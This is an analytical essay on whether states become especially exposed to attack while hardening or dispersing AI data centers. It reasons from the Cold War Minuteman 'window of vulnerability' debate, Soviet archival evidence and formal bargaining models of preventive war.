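# Windows of vulnerability while AI compute is being hardened or dispersed

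## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI companies train their most capable models in a few very large data centers, which are in fixed locations and have little protection against missiles or drones. A government that comes to depend on these sites may bury the computers, disperse them or surround them with air defenses. Most of this takes years, and the state still relies on its existing sites in the meantime. Strategists use the term "window of vulnerability" for a limited period when a state's assets are easier to destroy than before or afterwards. The phrase became common during a Cold War dispute over American missile silos, and it fits data centers at least as well.

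The United Arab Emirates is a current example. It had planned a single 26-square-kilometer, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the biggest AI projects outside the United States. Officials began to rethink the plan after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors in 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Some may be underground, and those with the most sensitive data may be inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is still going ahead near an air base that hosts American troops, with some modifications to protect it from air attack. G42, the Emirati firm in charge, said work was progressing as planned,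 and Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the timetable.

Two claims are made about when a state that is hardening or dispersing its AI compute is most at risk of attack. One is that the risk is unusually high during the years of construction, because a rival can see that the state's computing capacity will soon be out of reach. The other is that the danger comes in the last weeks of a training run that a rival believes will be decisive. Both have a source in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that the pursuit of an AI "superweapon" could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and that rivals could sabotage an underground project during its long construction. Both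 claims are plausible at first sight, but the ease of an attack isn't enough to show that a rival would carry it out, since states also leave exposed targets alone for decades.

### Training runs, and why so few places host them

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. In a training run, chips spend weeks or months processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can run the model.

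During a training run, engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and resume from the latest one if machines fail. Google also kept several copies of its Gemini model within one group of chips so that work could restart faster, as Lockwood recounts in *Multicluster training*. Weights and checkpoints are files that can be stored on another continent, so an attack may wreck a building full of chips and leave the model unharmed.

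The chips are harder to spread out than the files. An ordinary data center runs millions of separate applications for many customers, while a training site runs "one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware", according to a manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and slow links leave expensive hardware idle. The need for short, fast connections is the main technical reason for building giant campuses. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design called Fairwater that packs chips as densely as possible and joins hundreds of thousands of them on a single network.

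The difficulty of getting electricity and permits also encourages developers to build large campuses, up to a point. A developer who has secured a grid connection, or permission for a power plant, has good reason to put as many chips as possible beside it, because both take a long time to get. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* gives figures for the wait for large transformers that range from two years to more than four, up from less than a year in the past. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program will burn gas on site to avoid the queue for the grid, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Past a certain size, the same shortages encourage developers to spread chips across several sites, because no single place can supply enough power soon enough. In an older analysis, SemiAnalysis argued that single-site training was nearing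 its limit for this reason, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning to train across several campuses.

The sites have still kept growing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks them, estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates of how much power each site could supply to its computers in November 2026. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 megawatts, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

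Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, say that such campuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in "a handful of fixed sites". They are right about the value, but an important model does not necessarily depend on one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classes xAI's Grok 3 as trained at a single location and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at several. Operators can also divide a large site among many users and tasks, so the biggest building a rival finds on a satellite image may hold the computers that answer customers' questions.

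### Four ways to protect compute

Survivable compute is computing capacity that would still work after an attack. A state can get it by hardening its sites, dispersing them, moving them or defending them, and some of these methods take much longer than others.

Hardening reduces the damage from a hit. Light hardening means perimeter walls and blast-proof panels, which one security vendor, quoted in The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, expects to add 5 to 7% to the cost of a site. Heavy hardening means a bunker. Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas bunker firm, told Jones (2026) for *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that a bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of building above ground, and takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Hendrycks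 and colleagues are far more pessimistic and say construction can take three to five times as long as normal.

Part of the gap comes from scale. Most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block, while Hendrycks and colleagues mean the world's largest supercomputer, which would be hard to cool underground and harder still to enlarge later. Hall also sells bunkers, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue against building them, so neither is a disinterested source. The baseline is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the big projects Epoch AI follows.

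Dispersal limits what any one strike can destroy. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites, each beside an existing gas power plant and linked by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber in total, and concludes that it is technically feasible. The run would use data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data and the sites regularly combine their adjustments. If the sites were equal, losing one would remove about 4% of the capacity. The sites would still average more than 400 megawatts each, about half of what Abilene has now, so an attacker would face more targets, but they would still be large.

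Limited network bandwidth makes it hard to scatter compute much more finely. A typical home internet connection can send about 60 megabits per second, which is very little for training, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* judges it unlikely that developers who train this way will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Copying files to distant regions is much easier, and the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that it is the cheapest way to protect data. It would protect an AI developer's weights and checkpoints almost immediately but leave the chips as exposed as before.

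Mobility protects a target, such as a missile submarine, by keeping an attacker from knowing where to aim. It suits compute badly, because a machine that needs hundreds of megawatts cannot move far from its power supply. A stationary site can instead be concealed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an undersea training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. It finds power and cooling manageable, but describes the links between chips and the hands-on maintenance as severe obstacles that only a wealthy state willing to accept large delays could overcome. It considers underground or disguised buildings on land a likelier choice. The undersea run would use only about an eighth of the capacity that Epoch attributes to Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026.

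Active defense stops or misleads the weapon before it arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles, but many attackers have only drones and slower missiles. The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones also cites, points out that Gulf states have long defended refineries and desalination plants, and asks whether data centers will get the same protection. Interceptors could shorten a window of vulnerability because they can cover an existing campus or a building site before the bunkers are finished.

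### What makes a period a window

A "window" here has a start and an end, somebody knows about it, and an attack works markedly better inside it than outside it. People often use the word for almost any time of weakness, which is too loose for testing the two claims.

"Works better" needs a measure, and the most useful one is delay, meaning how much later an attack makes a program reach its goal. The number of chips destroyed would be a misleading measure, because a developer with spare capacity and a recent checkpoint may lose a great many chips with very little delay. If D(t) is the delay that an attack at time t would cause, a window is an interval from t₁ to t₂ during which D(t) is clearly larger than before t₁ or after t₂, and that the owner, the rival or both know about.

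A large data center that stays above ground and undefended for as long as it operates is highly vulnerable. But it has no window of vulnerability, because an attack next year would work as well as an attack today, and might destroy more if the site is growing. A rival may still decide to strike, but the site's level of protection gives the rival no reason to hurry.

Now suppose the owner starts to dig a bunker for the computers. The old site has been exposed since it first held enough compute to be worth destroying, and that exposure now has an end. The construction window is the last part of it, from the decision to build survivable compute until enough of that compute works. The decision opens this window without making the old site any easier to hit, and for the rival the window opens only when he learns of the decision.

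An owner's window of vulnerability is usually also a rival's window of opportunity. But an owner may know of a weakness that no rival has noticed, and a rival may see an opportunity that does not exist. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks the opportunities that states see are usually of this second kind. In his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he describes windows as "common in perception, rare in reality", and in his book *Causes of War* he blames many modern wars on such misperceptions. He defines windows more broadly than we do here, since for him any shift in the relative power of two states can open one. His warning still applies, because a false belief that time is running out can cause an attack as easily as a true one.

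Of the two periods, a rival can follow the construction of a data center much more easily than a training run. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* says an adversary can locate and measure a data center's physical footprint, and Epoch's database shows how much an outsider can learn from commercial satellite images and permits. The study behind that article, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), cites the Cold War lists of airfields and silos and considers it plausible that states will target key clusters of data centers too. An outsider can judge a building's progress from its concrete and cooling towers, but cannot tell from them that a training run inside has three weeks left.

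An attack in either period would normally be preventive: it would aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when that rival is not about to attack. A preemptive strike responds to a belief that the other side is about to attack. Van Evera gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as an example of preemption and lists Japan's war on the United States in 1941 as preventive. The incentive to preempt comes from the advantage of striking first, which both sides share. A closing window gives a reason to attack only to the side whose prospects are getting worse, while the owner of a half-finished bunker wants to avoid any conflict. The distinction is less clear if a rival expects the owner to use a finished model as a weapon at once, because the people ordering an attack on the training run would then begin to see it as preemptive.

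Finally, a highly vulnerable site may still be unlikely to be attacked, because a rival also needs a reason to strike and a willingness to live with the consequences. *Windows of opportunity*, a 1984 article in *International Security*, is subtitled "Do states jump through them?" Vogt and Kollars note that most American and Chinese data centers lie inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The buildings at Abilene may be no sturdier than those in Abu Dhabi, but bombing them would mean war with the United States. Conversely, Iran struck data centers in the Gulf before the Emirates had begun to reconsider their plans, so a closing construction window cannot explain the attack. For either claim to hold, an attack must be more likely during the period than it would be if the same site's exposure had no end in sight.

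## The Cold War window of vulnerability

From about 1976 to 1983, American strategists argued over whether the Soviet Union was about to gain an opportunity to attack that would last only a few years. The targets were roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which the US Air Force kept in underground concrete silos. As with today's data centers, the targets could not move, a safer replacement would take most of a decade to build, and the rival could watch the work from space. Researchers have since been able to compare American fears with Soviet records, which makes this one of the few alleged windows that anyone can check.

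### Two earlier alarms

American officials had put a date on the Soviet danger before. In 1950 Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, led the drafting of a secret paper called NSC-68. It predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs to do the United States grave damage, and 1954 became known as the "year of maximum danger". The forecast depended on a view of Soviet aims as well as a count of bombs. NSC-68 described the Soviet Union as "animated by a new fanatic faith", in a passage quoted by the Virginia Quarterly Review.

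The second alarm came in the late 1950s and concerned a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. In fact, the United States was ahead. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which the country's top military officer and the head of the CIA, among others, briefed President Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some senior Air Force and CIA officials apparently believed that American superiority might be great enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. Kennedy asked about timing and effects. Officials had described a window of opportunity to a president two years in advance, and the United States did not attack. We can't tell from a record of one meeting how seriously Kennedy took the plan, but the case is evidence against the idea that a window is enough to cause an attack.

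After the missile gap, many Americans also came to expect their intelligence services to exaggerate the Soviet threat. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought this was the wrong lesson, because American forecasters had predicted too few Soviet missiles and bombers for far longer than the three years or so of the supposed gap (Wohlstetter, 1974). By the mid-1970s, Americans had reasonable grounds to distrust a reassuring estimate.

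### How the silos came to look vulnerable

In the 1970s, missiles began to carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. When each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for every missile he destroyed, and in practice more. With several accurate warheads on each, he could destroy more missiles than he used. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), which draws on Soviet archives, the Soviet Union first deployed such missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. By the late 1970s, Americans discussing the threat often assumed that as few as 210 of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the American ones. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry about two for every American silo.

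*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the case Nitze made in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. Soviet missiles were bigger and could lift more, and Nitze's charts projected an immense Soviet advantage in lifting power within ten years. He also believed that Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, had prepared to fight a nuclear war and had a civil defense system for it. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, also feared that the Soviet advantage in lifting power would leave Minuteman missiles exposed in their silos.

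Later in 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let a panel of outsiders examine the same raw intelligence as the government's analysts. Nitze sat on this panel, known as Team B. In its report, written by the historian Richard Pipes, the panel blamed the analysts for a decade of faulty assumptions. Team B held that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to strike first, and it disputed the official figures for the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

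According to Podvig, the intelligence agencies thought in 1974 that half the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within about 470 meters of their targets. After Team B they generally assumed 400 meters, a change too small to matter much by itself. But in October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the missiles. The agencies apparently took these for a generation they had not expected until the early or mid-1980s, and estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 meters. They had expected the threat to the silos in the mid-to-late 1980s, and now expected it about five years earlier.

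The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials in which Nitze was prominent, took the argument to the public while opposing SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger was among the prominent people who changed their minds in these years. He dismissed nuclear superiority as meaningless in 1974 but worried about a coming Soviet superiority in 1979, according to excerpts republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

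The window would open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union had enough of its improved missiles in place, and close in the mid-to-late 1980s, when the United States expected to deploy new missiles. The closing date depended on how quickly the United States could build those missiles, just as the end of a construction window for compute depends on how quickly the owner can build.

### The silo arithmetic

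Analysts expressed a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. They expressed the strength of a silo as a lethal radius, the greatest distance at which an explosion of a given size would still destroy it. If misses scatter evenly around the target in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one working warhead destroys one silo is

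P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When the two distances are equal, P is one half, which is just the definition of CEP.

Suppose an attacker sends two warheads against each of 1,000 silos, 80% of the warheads work, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a working warhead has a 0.5 chance of destroying its silo, so each warhead sent has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance. A silo survives both with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so about 360 silos survive. If the lethal radius is 1.5 times the CEP, a working warhead's chance rises to 0.79, and the chance for each warhead sent rises to 0.63. A silo's chance of surviving both then falls to 0.136, so about 136 silos survive.

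Cutting the CEP by a third therefore removes more than 60% of the survivors. Larger warheads are a poor substitute for accuracy, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. An attacker would need about 3.4 times the yield to get the same improvement. Reliability also limits the attack, since even with perfect accuracy, both warheads would fail at 4% of the silos, leaving 40 missiles.

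The assumption of independence is harder to notice but matters a great deal, because it implies that luck averages out over 1,000 silos. In the second case, the number of survivors would nearly always fall within about 30 of 136, a range narrow enough for an attacker to plan around. But some errors affect every warhead at once. If the actual CEP had been 50 percent larger than Soviet planners estimated, 360 missiles would have survived instead of 136, and the planners could have learned of the mistake only by attacking. Warheads can also interfere with each other, which is known as fratricide. If every first explosion disabled the second warhead on its way to the same silo, about 242 silos would survive in the second case instead of 136.

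John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin focused on this kind of uncertainty in their 1976 *International Security* article "Strategic Vulnerability: The Balance between Prudence and Paranoia". A defender could sensibly assume that the enemy's missiles would work well, but an attacker who assumed the same about his own would be risking his country, because nobody had ever fired hundreds of them at once, or fired any of them along the route they would take in a war.

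### A remedy due at the end of the decade

According to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the search for something safer than the Minuteman silos began in the mid-1960s, when it became clear that fixed targets would eventually be vulnerable. By April 1979, one option in the department's *ICBM and Strategic Force Modernization Options* (1979) was to hide 200 new missiles among 5,200 shelters, with the first ready in fiscal year 1986 and the last in 1990. President Carter chose a version with 4,600 shelters that autumn.

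The missile was the MX, which carried ten warheads. In the scheme described in the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), each missile would have its own group of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. A large truck would move the missile and 22 decoys among them, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack all 23 shelters to be sure of hitting one missile. The scheme depended on making the decoys indistinguishable from the missile, down to details such as how a metal detector would respond to them.

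It also depended on having enough shelters. If a warhead has an 85% chance of destroying a shelter, an attack with 2,700 warheads destroys half of the 4,600 shelters and leaves 100 of the 200 missiles. But the Office, which advised Congress, thought that the Soviet Union could have about 7,000 warheads to spare by 1990. On the same assumptions, fewer than 20 missiles would survive an attack that size. For 100 to survive it, the system would need about 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles, and the cost of building it and running it for ten years would rise from $43.5 billion to $62.4 billion. The government would have to choose the larger size by 1983 or 1984, before its spies could know whether the Soviet Union was building the extra warheads.

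A half-finished shelter system would have been worth little. Its first missiles could have been ready in 1986 or 1987, but they would have been no safer than Minuteman until the shelters outnumbered the warheads that the Soviet Union could aim at them. If the missiles were put on small submarines instead, even the first boat at sea would have been hard to find, but none could have been ready before about 1990. The Office found that no option would close the window before the end of the decade.

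It also considered how the Soviet Union might react to the construction. Building at the planned pace might tempt Moscow to add warheads to stay ahead, while building much faster might persuade it that the race was pointless. So a rival could respond to a visible program by expanding its attack force instead of attacking early.

President Reagan had campaigned on the window of vulnerability, but his administration doubted the shelters from the start. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* recounts that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up a panel to review the options in March 1981. Reagan canceled the shelter plan that October. Congress did not accept a second plan, which was to pack 100 silos so tightly that incoming warheads would destroy one another. At the start of 1983, when the window was supposed to be open, the United States had not deployed a new missile or agreed on where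 to put one.

### Judging the forces together

Reagan then asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, to find a solution. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) thought that the Soviet Union could probably already destroy almost all of the silos with only part of its land-based force. It still recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, because it did not think the silos should be considered alone.

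The silos held only a minority of the American warheads. The Commission counted about 2,150 warheads on land-based missiles and about 5,000 on submarines, plus more than 300 bombers. Nitze himself expected a Soviet first strike to destroy about 90% of the land-based missiles, 35% of the submarine-launched ones and half of the bombers. At those rates, roughly 3,500 of the missile warheads and 165 of the bombers would survive.

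The bombers and land-based missiles also protected each other, because Soviet planners would struggle to time an attack on both. Soviet land-based missiles would take much longer to arrive than missiles fired from submarines near the American coast. If Soviet planners wanted every warhead to explode at the same moment, they would have to launch the land-based missiles first, and the American bombers on alert would take off as soon as the warning came. If they launched everything together, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the land-based missiles reached the silos. An American president could use that time to fire the Minutemen, after nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil. The Commission concluded that bombers and land-based missiles were "more survivable together" than either would be alone.

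A simpler proposal was to launch the missiles on warning, before any Soviet warhead had landed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this feasible and about $20 billion cheaper than the other choices. But a president would have to decide within minutes, using information from distant sensors, and the warning might be false. The Commission's reasoning did not depend on launching on warning, because the president in its example would be responding to actual explosions.

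Critics found weaknesses in the report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs* questioned whether the old silos were "good enough", and noted that the mutual protection would last only while submarines remained safe and Soviet weapons could not promptly threaten silos and bomber bases together. The political scientist Steven E. Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package". He argued that if submarines would stay safe for a long time, the country hardly needed the MX as insurance against their failure, and that existing missiles could provide that insurance anyway. His point about the MX was reasonable, but it supports the Commission's view that the silos were not decisive.

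For the longer term, the Commission proposed a small single-warhead missile, to be ready in the early 1990s. An attacker who uses two warheads to destroy a silo eliminates ten if the silo holds an MX, but only one if it holds the small missile. Spreading the same number of warheads over more launchers would therefore make each launcher less worth attacking, even if it was no harder to hit.

### The fear of coercion

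Many of those who warned of the window did not expect an attack. In Nitze's scenario, Soviet missiles destroy the Minuteman force but spare American cities. The president still has submarines, but their missiles are not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. He could only attack Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union would then use its remaining missiles on American ones, so he gives in. Nitze thought this very unlikely, but he worried that leaders on both sides could foresee this outcome. The Soviet Union would then take more risks around the world, and the United States would back down in the next crisis, as Moscow had over Cuba in 1962. He saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 as confirmation.

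Most of the objections to the first version do not apply to this one. Submarines and bombers do not rule it out, because the scenario already allows for them and the doubt is whether a president would dare to use them. The Commission also took this version seriously and wanted the MX partly to prevent "the coercion that would be possible" if people believed a Soviet attack could succeed.

But the scenario requires the attack to look limited, and it would not have. The Office of Technology Assessment cites estimates that an attack on missile fields, bomber bases and submarines in port would have killed 25 to 50 million Americans, many of them through fallout. A Soviet leader could hardly count on a president seeing that as restrained. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, rejected Nitze's comparisons between wars that killed 70 million and 100 million people, both because the catastrophes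 were so alike and because nobody could estimate the numbers that precisely. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1978 that the vulnerability of Minuteman was "unpleasantly real" but that Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible".

There was also little sign that Soviet leaders saw the opportunity. In September 1981, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* observed that the window thesis was "exclusively Western" and that no Soviet authority supported it. This silence is weak evidence, because a government planning to use a window would have no reason to announce it. Robert H. Johnson's 1983 *Foreign Affairs* article "Periods of Peril" criticized the window thesis more broadly, as one of a series of American alarms going back to NSC-68. In each, officials forecast a period when Soviet forces would be dangerously strong and gave too little thought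 to why Moscow would take the risk. That pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of the window thesis, though this fourth alarm could still have been true even though the earlier three were false.

### What the Soviet archives show

Podvig's main source is a collection of papers, including flight test results, that belonged to Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry in the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. Soviet planners put the CEP of the improved missiles at 350 to 400 meters, while American intelligence had estimated 220 to 280 meters. The midpoint of the Soviet range, 375 meters, is 1.5 times the midpoint of the American range, 250 meters. With an illustrative lethal radius of 375 meters, these midpoints give the same results as the two cases above, 360 and 136 survivors. The table applies the same assumptions to the full range of estimates.

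| Soviet missiles | Whose estimate | CEP in meters | Silos surviving out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type, deployed from 1974 | US intelligence, 1974 | 470 | 511 |
| First type, deployed from 1974 | US intelligence, after Team B | 400 | 403 |
| First type, deployed from 1974 | Soviet records | 650–700 | 698–732 |
| Improved type, deployed from 1979 | US intelligence | 220–280 | 94–186 |
| Improved type, deployed from 1979 | Soviet records | 350–400 | 315–403 |

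Podvig did a fuller calculation, using the actual mix of Soviet missiles and warheads. American intelligence had reported in 1981 that an attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80% of the American silos. He finds that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991. His case on capability is strong. His model reproduces the American results when he uses the American figures, so the disagreement comes from the data, not the method. The tests also covered only about 6,300 kilometers, while the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers away, and accuracy usually gets worse with distance.

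Podvig's evidence on Soviet intentions is good but less conclusive. In an internal debate around 1970, Soviet leaders decided to move away from vulnerable missiles that were useful mainly for striking first, and toward a force that could retaliate. They spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and equipment that would work after a nuclear attack. In 1980 they also shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. But they resumed work on a guided warhead in 1984, though they never deployed it, and better accuracy was a main aim of the improved missiles. Missiles built to survive an attack can also be used in a first strike. Podvig finds nothing in the documents that points to a first strike as the goal, which is about as much as such documents can establish.

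The archives also show that Soviet silos were weaker than the Americans believed. In 1979 about 40% of them could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, while American estimates reached 5,000 and higher. Podvig calculates that about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike, some 40% fewer than American intelligence believed. Each side was therefore wrong about the other's silos, and the Soviet Union was more vulnerable to a first strike than the United States.

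Soviet officers also misread Minuteman. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which former officials recalled studying satellite photographs of lightly covered American silos set close together. The high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. The silos' exposure made the United States look aggressive, which is a different danger from tempting the Soviet Union to attack.

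If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders had no window to exploit in the early 1980s and would have known this from their own test results, so the peace of those years does not prove that states ignore windows. The American decision not to act on the expected superiority of 1963 is better evidence on that point. The 1980s episode does show that a government with excellent satellites and an accurate count of its rival's missiles could be badly wrong about when it would be in danger, because it had misjudged one number that satellites could not measure.

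### From silos to compute

For a data center, the uncertain number is how long an attack would delay the owner, not the CEP. The accuracy of Soviet missiles mattered so much because the silos were built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. An ordinary data center is not, and a modern military could almost certainly wreck one. The delay is harder to estimate because satellite photographs show little of the owner's spare capacity, checkpoints or supply of new chips. A rival who overestimates the delay will see a window where there is none, much as Team B did from the position of the potential target.

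The Commission's method also partly applies to AI compute. The Commission asked whether American forces as a whole could still do their job after an attack, so one vulnerable part did not make the whole force vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to a state with one exposed campus and plenty of compute elsewhere. The Commission's proposal to put less value in each target amounts to dispersal. But the parts of the American force protected one another because bombers could take off and missiles could be fired during an attack, whereas chips at other sites cannot be moved away when the first site is hit.

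The largest difference between missiles and compute is what they are for. Minuteman existed to retaliate, and a small remnant could still do that. If 136 missiles out of 1,000 survived, they could destroy a great many cities, and the attacker would have failed to prevent retaliation, which was the only reason to attack. An attack on compute is meant to deprive the owner of the compute itself, so it can achieve much of its aim even if some chips survive. If 13.6% of a state's chips survived, a training run that would have taken three months on all of them would take about 22 months, even if the surviving chips could work together perfectly. The share of compute that has to survive depends on what the owner needs it for, but it will usually be far larger than the share of missiles a deterrent needs.

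This makes data centers more tempting targets than silos were, but an attack on them would leave the owner's armed forces intact. The Soviet leader in Nitze's scenario at least destroyed the weapons best able to hit back at his own missiles. A rival who bombed an American data center would destroy none of those weapons, and would have to rely entirely on the president deciding that the lost buildings and chips were not worth a war.

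## Why a closing window might cause a war

A government that bombs another great power's data centers risks a catastrophic war, so it must expect something even worse if it waits. Political scientists have a theory of when a declining state sees waiting as worse than attacking a rising one, developed from cases such as Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. For AI, the rising state is the one that owns the compute, and the declining state is the rival that expects to lose ground to it.

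In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1987) listed the beliefs that make a state want to fight now: that it is declining quickly and will end up far behind, that a later war is likely, and that it can win today with acceptable losses. *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) added conditions that also apply to limited strikes. A permanent shift in power is more alarming than a temporary one, and a state that can find allies or rearm has less reason to attack. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the benefit of a strike may be too brief to justify the risk. Levy treats the preventive motive as one cause among several, because he cannot think of a war for which it was enough by itself.

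### The promise a rising state cannot make

These conditions explain why a declining state might prefer war to doing nothing, but they don't explain why the two sides fail to make a deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and one of them has a 70% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. That state can expect 60 from fighting, and its opponent can expect 20. Any division that gives the first state between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than a war would.

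Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that such settlements still exist when power is shifting. A rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it should be willing to make concessions now and promise more later. But once it is strong, it has no reason to keep its promise, and no court or police force can make it do so. The declining state knows this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

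In Fearon's version, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it expects no attack. His main example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Even without invading, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary's stability was at stake. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have been pointless because it was obviously unenforceable.

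Levy counts the likelihood of a later war among the factors that drive a state to attack, but Fearon's argument does not depend on it. If Fearon is right, a rival that was certain the owner would never use AI to attack anyone could still have a reason to strike if it expected worse terms on trade, territory or influence. Reassurance about the owner's intentions would not help much, because both sides in Fearon's model already understand each other's intentions perfectly.

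### A model with two periods

A small model shows how bad the future has to look. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state attacks in the first period, it wins with probability p₁. If it waits until the second, it wins with probability p₂. Attacking costs it c, which it pays once, and the winner takes the prize for all the remaining periods. Neither state discounts the future. Attacking at once is therefore worth

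2p₁ − c

To find the best possible peace, start at the end. In the second period the declining state could attack and expect p₂ − c. The rising state offers exactly that much, or nothing if the figure is negative. In the first period, the most the rising state can do is hand over the whole prize, which is worth 1. It cannot bind itself to be generous in the second period. So the best peace is worth

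1 + the larger of (p₂ − c) and 0

| p₁ | p₂ | c | War now | Best peace | Declining state prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.75 | Peace |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Peace |

In the first row, the declining state's chance of winning falls sharply, and even the whole of the first period's prize would not make up for what it will lose. In the second row, its chance barely falls. In the third row, its chance also falls sharply, but the losses from war would be nearly as large as a full period's prize. In the last row, the declining state is already too weak to gain from attacking.

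The declining state does better by going to war if p₂ and c are both smaller than 2p₁ − 1, which is 0.8 when p₁ is 0.9. In the first row, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't make peace more attractive relative to war. The declining state expects 0.1 less from war, but it also expects 0.1 less from peace, because its threat to fight in the second period is weaker and it would get a worse settlement. In this model, raising the cost of an attack prevents it only if the increase is very large.

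The speed of the shift matters because concessions take time to hand over. In the table, the declining state's chance of winning falls within a single period, and the rising state can give up at most one period's prize before that happens. If the chance fell slowly enough, the concession in each period could cover the loss. Powell (2006) generalized this in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where bargaining fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than the surplus that peace leaves to share.

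Powell also solved a version without a last period, in which war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are fighting over. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, its chance has to be about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. A closing window therefore leads to war only if the shift in power is both large and fast, and war would leave enough of the prize intact to make attacking worthwhile.

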